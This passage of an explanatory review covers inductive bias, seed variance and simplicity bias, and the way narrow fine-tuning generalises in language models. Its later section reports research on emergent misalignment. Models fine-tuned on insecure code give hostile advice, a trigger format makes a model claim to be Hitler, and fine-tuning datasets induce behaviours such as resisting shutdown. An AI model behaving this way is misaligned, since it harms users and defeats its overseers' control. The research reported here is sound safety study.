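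Low loss helps explain the stable results. Any probability a model gives to ungrammatical sentences leaves less for the sentences in the corpus, so training pushes every run to prefer grammatical sentences. But training doesn't push the runs to agree on how to continue an ungrammatical prompt, as the $a^nb^n$ runs showed.

### Whether larger models agree more

Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that the spread shrinks as models get larger, at least on ordinary text. Their largest models, with 410 million parameters, may have looked less alike than usual because they included one of the two runs of that size with loss spikes. In tests on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that wider networks learned more similar predictions and internal representations.

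D'Amour and colleagues found less encouraging results when they compared image classifiers trained alike. Pairs of standard models disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Pairs of larger models with much more pretraining disagreed less, but their disagreement still rose from 9.4% to 25.3%. The larger models also shared their pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, so some of their agreement may not be due to size.

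On the paraphrase task, the larger BERT was much less consistent between training runs than the smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimates that, with an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would be 2.08 percentage points for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller. This is weak evidence about scale in general, because fine-tuning BERT is known to fail badly in some runs.

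The largest models in the repeated next-token pretraining described here have 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's set of ten 7-billion-parameter models, but the intermediate versions were not public. Training many copies of a large model is expensive, so there is little direct evidence about whether the trend continues in larger models.

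Even if it does, agreement on held-out text is an average over ordinary prompts, so like low loss, it guarantees little about a rare prompt. It seems plausible that models that agree more closely on ordinary text would also agree more often on strange prompts, because each model uses the same weights for both. To test this, someone would have to repeat the seed comparison at several sizes on prompts unlike the training text.

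### Why agreement doesn't make a prediction right

If two copies disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign that a prompt is unusual. Agreement is harder to interpret because all the copies can give the same wrong answer.

In the BERT experiment, all 100 models got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary held-out sentence pairs wrong. Some of those pairs probably have the wrong label, but others are simple. For example, every model failed to label "The Kal nodded" as contradicting a sentence saying that the Kal shook its head from side to side.

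The models' answers about passive sentences were even more uniform. They were 99% to 100% correct when the second sentence followed from the first, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". When it didn't follow, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", they were only 0% to 4% correct. All 100 models had evidently learned to answer yes in both cases. A researcher who tested only passives would have found almost no spread between seeds, and could easily have concluded that the models had learned the grammar.

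Agreement can also fall as models improve. In the Pythia runs, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the runs were all giving the same wrong default answer.

The copies agree in these cases because they share an architecture, a training algorithm and a corpus, and therefore almost all of their inductive bias. Changing the seed reveals only some of the hypotheses that fit the data, those that this training procedure is fairly likely to reach. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat the spread between seeds as a conservative measure of how much the data leave open. This measure can miss a lot. Reizinger and colleagues adversarially trained transformers that fit the grammar well but never balanced a broken prompt, and nothing in the 20 ordinary runs suggested that this was possible.

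McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2018, in which McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 copies each of six types of network on examples that fitted two rules equally well. Copies of some types consistently chose the same rule, while copies of other types split, with some strongly preferring one rule and some the other. Because the examples fitted both rules, the data could not have caused the agreement, which must have come from the networks and the way they were trained.

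## What selects among hypotheses that fit equally well

When two rules fit every example equally well, Bayes' rule shows why more examples of the same kind won't separate them. For hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which is how plausible $A$ was compared with $B$ before the data. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under $A$ divided by its probability under $B$. If each example is equally probable under both hypotheses, this ratio is 1 whether there are ten examples or ten billion, so the odds never change. The Tuesday and working-day rules for the bin lorry are an example.

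A common choice of prior gives each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its description length: the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. If one rule takes 40 bits and the other 50, the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter rule. Now suppose some examples do separate the rules, and that each rule gives probability 0.99 to the output it predicts and 0.01 to the other rule's output. An example that agrees with the longer rule then has a likelihood ratio of 99. One such example cuts the odds to about 10 to 1, and a second makes them about 10 to 1 in favour of the longer rule. The preference for the shorter rule would have decided every prediction on unseen prompts, but it took only two informative examples to overturn it. (Nothing in the calculation makes the shorter rule true, or harmless.)

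Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal predictor of this kind for language models by adapting Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which averages over all computable hypotheses and gives shorter ones more weight. In the original theory, the training text and the prompt form one sequence, and the predictions converge on the right ones whatever the weights. The adapted version separates them, and its predictions after impossible prompts depend on the weights even with unlimited data. No computer can run this predictor, so it is a standard for what a model should do. Whether real networks behave at all like it is an empirical question.

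### Why training might favour simple functions

Researchers have found that training often ends at simple functions when complicated ones would fit the data equally well, even though networks don't compute description lengths. They call this tendency simplicity bias and have proposed several explanations for it.

More weight settings may compute simple functions than complex ones. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen give the same output for every input, four copy or invert one input, and the other seven each compute a different function that depends on both inputs. So 59% of the settings compute a constant function, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions of two bits are constant.

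Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a similar imbalance in deep networks, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025). If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, it would usually pick a simple function. Training isn't random in this way, so the imbalance is probably only part of the explanation. The imbalance depends on the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it above all to the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside each neuron. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks with specialised activation functions that favour complex functions.

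Another candidate is a bias towards functions whose output rarely changes when one part of the input does. For functions of $n$ bits, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define the sensitivity of a function $f$ as

$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\big(f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

where $x$ is a random string and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. On 20 bits, copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. Taking the majority of five chosen bits has a sensitivity of 1.875, because each of the five matters only when the other four are evenly split. Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) has the maximum, 20, since flipping any bit changes the answer.

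Earlier experiments had found that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, do. Peters and colleagues tested how this bias affects learning when the training inputs contain errors. They flipped each input bit with a fixed probability but kept the label of the original string. On majority functions with modest noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. But on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, transformers typically reached near-optimal accuracy on noisy held-out data but failed on clean inputs.

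For example, suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25 before the network sees it. When the network receives 111, the probability that the original string was 111 is only 0.42, so the best guess is 0. The best guess for every other string is also 0. A network that always answers 0 therefore gets the best possible score on noisy data but is wrong about a clean 111. Since the simpler function scores best on the noisy data, the failure is not due to inductive bias alone. Peters and colleagues attribute the failures they found to noisy data and inductive bias together.

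If the same bias holds for text, changing one word of a common prompt would usually change the continuation very little. A model would then continue a planning application for a bungalow on Neptune much as it would one for a bungalow in Norwich. This is a guess, since the experiments used strings of bits.

### Flat minima and equal loss

The training algorithm could also favour some solutions over others. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of text and moves the weights a little way downhill. Because the next token is partly a matter of chance, the estimates stay noisy even when the model is perfect, and so the weights keep moving. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, prove that under certain conditions this movement has a direction. On the set $\Gamma$ of weight settings with minimal loss,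 the weights $\theta$ drift according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big]$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}[\nabla^2 L]$, adds up how sharply the loss $L$ curves upwards along each weight. Under the equation, the weights therefore move towards flatter minima, where small changes to them raise the loss less. Flatness may be related to sensitivity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a result by Hahn and Rofin that sensitive functions correspond to sharp minima in transformers, which makes these functions hard to learn.

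Liu and colleagues tested whether flatness matters using training text generated from artificial grammars and other sources with known probabilities, so they knew the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers to fill in masked words, as BERT does. Then they froze each network and trained a simple classifier to recover hidden grammatical categories from its internal representations. They also trained an adversarial version with an extra objective meant to spoil those representations without raising the loss. Finally, they worked out the score of a lookup table whose only representation of a text is the list of correct probabilities.

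| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss and the least useful representations. On a third task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 (lower is flatter) and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial network had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Larger networks were also flatter and more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

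These results show that training selects among networks with equal loss, but they are only indirect evidence about unseen prompts. The tests mostly used text like the training text, and accuracy depended on a classifier that Liu and colleagues added afterwards. The theorem covers plain gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, but the experiments used a different algorithm, AdamW.

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about strings of matched brackets that comes closer to the problem of unseen prompts. A one-layer network can fill in a masked bracket either by counting opening and closing brackets or by memorising strings with many random features. The flattest solution uses counting. After a little further training on random bracket strings, most of which are not properly matched, this solution almost certainly gets the count right for all such strings.

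However, flatness is a property of the weights rather than of the hypothesis. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, and the correct product is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, but with a squared-error loss, $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, their Hessian traces are 4 and about 200. Drifting from the second setting to the first increases flatness without changing the hypothesis. Flatness can select between two hypotheses only if one has flatter settings than the other.

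The drift also depends on the training algorithm. In simplified networks, ordinary gradient descent learns one component of the solution at a time, which keeps the network simple early in training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, a newer algorithm, removes this bias toward simplicity. Results about gradient descent may therefore not apply to models trained with other algorithms.

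### Architectures on broken prompts

Architecture strongly affects whether a network keeps following one rule after a prompt has broken another. In the rule-extrapolation tests, Mészáros and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs and with Mamba, a more recent network that, like an LSTM, carries a memory forward through the text. The table gives the share of rule-breaking prompts that each network completed according to the rule it could still follow, averaged over five seeds.

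| Training language | Rule still possible | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A b, then any a's and b's with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 100.0% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15.4% | 37.6% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
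| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets nest | 12.7% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
| Paired brackets that needn't nest | Square brackets pair up | 12.7% | 100.0% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The figures are slightly inflated because Mészáros and colleagues used the highest accuracy each network reached. That may be why their transformer scored 65.7% on $a^nb^n$, while Reizinger and colleagues found 43.7%.

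The clearest comparison is on nested brackets. The LSTM and the transformer had similar losses (0.266 and 0.273), and both followed the rules on at least 96% of ordinary prompts. On broken prompts the LSTM scored 54.3% and the transformer 98.0%, so the architecture made a difference that hardly showed on ordinary prompts. The results for the two languages with an even number of a's are harder to interpret. The transformer also did badly on ordinary prompts in those languages, so its failures on broken prompts don't show that it had learned a different rule that fits the training text.

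Mészáros and colleagues also found that a transformer trained on $a^nb^n$ learned the ordering rule before the counting rule, which they attribute to the ordering rule being simpler. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes other work in which transformers typically learn interactions between a few inputs before interactions between many. Both results fit a simplicity bias, but the order in which a network learns two rules doesn't necessarily predict which one it keeps when they conflict.

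### Turning statements into questions

Experiments on English grammar test the choice between two rules more directly. To turn "Your zebras do chuckle" into a question, a learner could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or move the main verb's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which depends on how phrases nest). Both rules give "Do your zebras chuckle?", but they differ on "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

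McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where the rules differ. They ran each architecture 100 times. Among the architectures that read a sentence word by word, the median share of questions that began with the hierarchical rule's word ranged from 1% to 78%. Some of this variation came from details with no obvious connection to grammar. For example, an LSTM's score rose from 5% to 43% when it was given a function, taken from another architecture, that keeps the values in memory between −1 and 1. Scores also varied with the seed, from 17% to 90% across runs of a single architecture.

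Some networks that favoured the hierarchical rule for questions did not favour it on a second task, changing past tense to present. For "My zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", to agree with "zebra", and the linear rule gives "swim", to agree with the nearest noun. Every word-by-word network overwhelmingly followed the linear rule on this task. Only a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks (99% and 94%). *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) gave transformers a stack, a form of memory suited to nested phrases. This strengthened their preference for the hierarchical rule, again by different amounts on different tasks.

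These preferences were easy to override. When McCoy and colleagues' training data included questions that only one rule could explain, both the word-by-word and the tree-based networks learned whichever rule the data supported, and got the first word right 100% of the time. We would expect this from the Bayesian calculation.

Ordinary transformers at first seemed to have a strong linear bias. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a median score of 0.03% for the hierarchical rule. But *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon, when accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, and on datasets where earlier studies had reported less than 20%, the average score over ten seeds reached 80%. Networks of medium depth switched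 to the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. Accuracy on ordinary sentences could not be used to detect the switch because it was already near its maximum.

The training objective also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives and found that only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. A language model has to predict the original statement as well as the question, whereas some of the other objectives score only the question. But *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) found that training transformers to predict the next word in speech addressed to children, before teaching them to form questions, made them less likely to follow the hierarchical rule. Next-word prediction may therefore favour the hierarchical rule only when the training text is suitable.

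Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, identified one kind of suitable text. They trained transformers to form questions and to copy statements unchanged. The training questions always fitted both rules, and only the statements varied. Without statements in which a clause interrupts the main sentence, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", runs from all 50 seeds learned the linear rule. When all the copied statements were of this kind, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. With a mixture, some runs swung back and forth between the rules during training, and those that settled ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on questions that distinguish the rules, depending on the seed. Every run scored 100% on questions like those in training.

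The variety of the interrupted statements also mattered. When they came in fewer than five grammatical structures, the networks handled those structures correctly but did not extend the rule to new ones. With at least 50 structures, the networks reliably adopted the general rule.

Description lengths suggest why copying statements affects how a network forms questions. Suppose the linear rule takes 10 bits, and the hierarchical rule takes 5 bits plus 30 bits of machinery for working out how phrases nest. Considered alone, the linear rule is 25 bits shorter. But if the network already needs that machinery to predict the interrupted statements, the hierarchical rule adds only 5 bits and becomes the shorter choice. On this account, what a base model does after a novel prompt depends partly on what it had to learn for quite different text.

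Ahuja and colleagues wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for a simple verb-agreement task and compared them by fit and simplicity. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better, but failed to in a case where the linear grammar scored better. They also found that a trained network can contain separate parts that implement each rule. These parts coexisted throughout training unless the data included examples that distinguished the two rules. A network may therefore still contain both rules even if its answers nearly always follow one.

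### Simple in which language?

A rule's description length depends on the language that describes it. A council whose calendar numbers the working days of each week could write "day 2" for the second working day but might need a longer entry for "every Tuesday". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That number can easily be more than 10, and a difference of 10 bits was enough for odds of 1,024 to 1, so someone could make either rule the simpler one by choosing the language. A rule that seems simple to people also may not be simple for a network. "An even number of a's" is a short rule in English and in most programming languages, but the transformers did worst on the formal languages that required it.

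One reply is that the network determines the language, and researchers can measure the network's bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* describes work suggesting that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data in RASP, a programming language modelled on a transformer's operations. Sensitivity is another measure, and it is highest for parity, which is consistent with the poor results on even numbers.

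A measured bias is informative only if it predicts what the network will do on a new task. If "simple" just means whatever the network learned, the explanation fits every result. Ahuja and colleagues' grammars do fairly well by this standard, since the comparison matched the failure as well as the successes. The recurrent networks do badly, because the architecture that scored 78% on questions scored 0% on verb tense, so a bias measured on the first task would have given the wrong prediction for the second. Depth, activation function, training algorithm and length of training can all change the bias, so a measurement on one network may not hold for another.

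It isn't clear how to apply these measures to base models. "Continue the Neptune application as a joke" and "continue it as a genuine council file" both draw on a great deal that the model has learned from other text, and there is no obvious way to count the extra bits each would need. It would be more practical to test many prompts that allow both readings, such as applications for a conservatory on the Moon or a loft conversion in Atlantis, and see whether the model's choices on some predict its choices on the rest.

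## What narrow fine-tuning shows about large models

Instead of training a large model from scratch, researchers can fine-tune an existing one on a few thousand examples and then test it on unrelated prompts. The examples usually fit at least two hypotheses, a narrow one in which the model's behavior changes only on prompts like the examples, and a broad one in which it changes on other prompts too. Researchers use the unrelated prompts to distinguish between them.

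### Insecure code and hostile advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks, in each of which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and gave no warning. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. About 20% of its answers to questions unrelated to programming were misaligned (contrary to what its developers intended), compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a contract killer. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

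The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets. One had the same requests but secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second taught the model to produce the same code, the flaws alone can't explain the hostile answers.

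The narrow hypothesis here is "put hidden flaws in code, and otherwise behave as before", and the broad one is "be an assistant that means users harm". The broad hypothesis may be easier for a large model to learn, even though the narrow one leaves most behaviour unchanged. The experiments on forming questions suggested that a network learns a rule more easily when it already has the machinery for it. A model that has learned to predict web text can already write villains, who tend to be harmful in more than one way. Restricting such a character's harm to code would make the rule longer, so a preference for short descriptions would favour the broad hypothesis. Other researchers have argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind.

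Some evidence from the models' internal activity supports this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a search for features, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The feature that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment responded most strongly, in the pretraining text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

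In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the idea of a general evil persona. When they rewrote advice datasets as code, and the insecure-code dataset as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also computed a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

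These results are evidence against the idea that every dataset flips the same single switch. They are weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already knows, since the model could know several. Vetter and colleagues' features included sarcasm, deception and manipulation as well as personas.

The effect is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it on both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed it on one seed. The effect also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 but was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. If the broad rule were simply easier to learn, one might expect the model to learn it first.

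*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

### Old bird names

Betley and colleagues later described similar effects, which they called weird generalization, from fine-tuning on harmless datasets. In the best-known case, they fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. The training data fit both a narrow hypothesis, "use old names for birds, and otherwise answer as usual", and a broad one, "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". The two hypotheses predict different answers to a question such as "What year is it?"

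The broad rule might be simpler for the model because of its pretraining text. In an online comment on the experiment, Saarikivi thinks this text almost certainly had many nineteenth-century speakers and none who adopted a nineteenth-century persona only when asked to name birds. On this view, the model already has the broad rule and would have to learn the narrow one. To test this, Saarikivi suggests mixing modern answers to other questions into the training data. If the narrow rule is more complex for the model, the model might then need more bird examples to become equally good at using the old names.

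Another of the datasets links random numbers to places and uses old German names, such as "Danzig" for the number 91. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeats this experiment on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o is thought to be. The training examples contained no nationalist text, but the model began to volunteer German nationalism and imperial and Nazi-era history. It could instead have learned the narrow rule "give old German names when asked for a place".

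In a third experiment, the training data for GPT-4.1 included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary questions with ordinary answers. The 90 biographical questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that the resulting model normally identified as ChatGPT, but when asked its name in the unusual format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. It was also broadly misaligned in that format. The ordinary examples contradicted the rule "always be Hitler", but the training data fit both "be Hitler in this format" and "give these biographical answers in this format". The model's Hitler-like behaviour extended beyond the biographical answers but was mostly limited to the unusual format.

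### Explaining the behaviour in the prompt

If the model adopts a broad rule because it is a simple explanation of the examples, giving it another explanation should change what it learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the model on examples with an added instruction that asked for an unwanted trait, then tested it without the instruction.

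Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model later stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

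They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, and another contained unusual but not evil artistic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment on all three, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without it. In this sense, the instruction moved the models from the broad hypothesis towards the narrow one.

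Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. The mathematics of log loss makes this plausible. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, and $z$ is that token's score before the softmax, then

$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

so training pushes the score up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary maths problem and 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The push falls from 0.98 to 0.1. The instruction does not make capitals any more likely, so the push towards capitals remains strong.

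Another experiment supports this explanation. An instruction that made sense only with knowledge of an invented fact had no effect at first, but it worked after the researchers taught the model the fact.

### Whether the model learned only the training format

A trait might also disappear when the instruction is removed if the model has learned to show the trait only when the instruction is present, which researchers call conditionalization. The training examples fit this rule if they all have the same instruction. In a test without the instruction, the model would then behave just like one that had never learned the trait. A fixed instruction could also tie the wanted habits to the training format, so a weaker trait at test time doesn't prove that the instruction worked by explaining the trait.

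A comparison by Tan and colleagues shows that the format alone can't fully explain why an instruction used in training reduces misalignment. They trained a model with a placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of flawed code. Like the effective instruction, the placebo was used throughout training and left out of the test, but it did not reduce misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models keep conditional versions of the trait. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The harmless instructions brought back misalignment in this model but didn't cause it in the original model or in one trained on secure code. For the Hitler dataset, they used the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected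 character". Most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction. They did so almost every time when given the training instruction, and at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models had evidently learned to respond to something about the instruction's wording, not only its meaning.

Other attempts to prevent misalignment left a similar gap between ordinary questions and questions that resembled the training data.

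| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned on ordinary questions | Misaligned on questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3%, when asked to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41%, with the same request |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1%, with a note about preparing a class |
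| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 4.3%, when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry |

The third row qualifies the original control. Insecure code for teaching had seemed harmless, but the tests had not used prompts that looked like the training examples. (GPT-4o showed hardly any effect on this dataset, so the result depends on the model.)

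*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of a suppressed behaviour when the internal activity they produced in the fine-tuned model was closer to that produced by the training prompts. This measure predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments that changed internal similarity directly. They moved the model's internal representation under a particular opening instruction closer to its default persona, and the effects of later training under that instruction then spread more widely.

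*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) finds that misaligned behaviour still leaks into other prompts when the marker is an invented word, which might seem safer than an English instruction because it has no meaning that other prompts could share. Negating the instruction or replacing the invented word with English synonyms often still produced the behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

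### Predicting the result in advance

If researchers understood what makes one hypothesis cheaper than another, they should be able to predict the effects of a dataset before training on it. Li and colleagues tried to do this using only the model as it was before fine-tuning. They recorded its internal activity $h(x)$ on each test prompt $x$ and the average activity $c$ on the training prompts, and defined the distance between them as

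$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\,c\big)$$

They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to 822 user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

The distance does predict where an effect will be strongest, but probably less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the best-performing layer of each network. For the three advice datasets, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer also tended to be closer to the training data, which could explain part of the correlation. The distance also doesn't predict what the effect will be.

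*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the more often a fine-tuned model shows a persona on prompts from the training domain, the more often it shows that persona on other prompts. The two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A line fitted to some models predicted the rates of a model left out of the fit with a median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 for a sycophantic persona and 0.67 for an unsafe one. To make such a prediction, a developer would still have to know which persona to measure.

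It is difficult to guess from fine-tuning data which persona a model will adopt. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look mostly unremarkable but change a model's behaviour in one of eight chosen ways, such as giving it a nineteenth-century persona. Of the datasets that produced this persona in the small model used for the search, 85% also made it more common in all five other models tested.

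Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would produce. They were right 63% of the time, where random guessing would have scored 50% because many datasets produced several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%. Part of its lead came from often guessing "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. When the only correct answer was the behaviour each dataset was designed to produce, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, where random guessing would have scored 12.5%. The search favoured surprising datasets, so both would probably do better on ordinary ones.

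### How far the results apply to pretraining

A fine-tuned model starts with strong tendencies that it learned from its pretraining text and, in most of these experiments, from later training as an assistant. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples then selects among behaviours the model can already produce. A network with random starting weights has not learned to imitate villains or Victorians, so these experiments provide little evidence about which rules such a network would learn most easily.

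A pretraining corpus also distinguishes between many hypotheses that a narrow dataset leaves open. It contains old bird names in modern reference works as well as in nineteenth-century ones, and insecure code written by people who give kind advice. In this respect, Dubiński and colleagues' mixed datasets resemble pretraining more closely than the original insecure-code experiment does. Results from those datasets suggest that a base model could easily learn different behaviours for different contexts, and that a strange prompt might trigger one of them because it happens to resemble the associated context.

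A little evidence comes from models without assistant training. Schreiber and Goldstein's inconsistent cases include two base models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, which became misaligned on one seed each. Assistant training may therefore not be necessary for the effect, but both models had learned from an enormous amount of text.

Changing the pretraining text would test the role of learned preferences more directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models with different pretraining mixtures, including one with extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no mixture was consistently better than the others. Those changes were not enough to prevent misalignment, but all four mixtures may still have contained many human villains.

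*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varies the pretraining data more thoroughly, using small models and artificial tasks. Raising the share of pretraining examples that showed the later "misaligned" behaviour from 32.5% to 100% barely changed how far misalignment spread from an easy task. Repeating the experiment in natural language would require training many large models from scratch, which the paper describes as prohibitively expensive.

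## Longer inputs and new combinations of familiar parts

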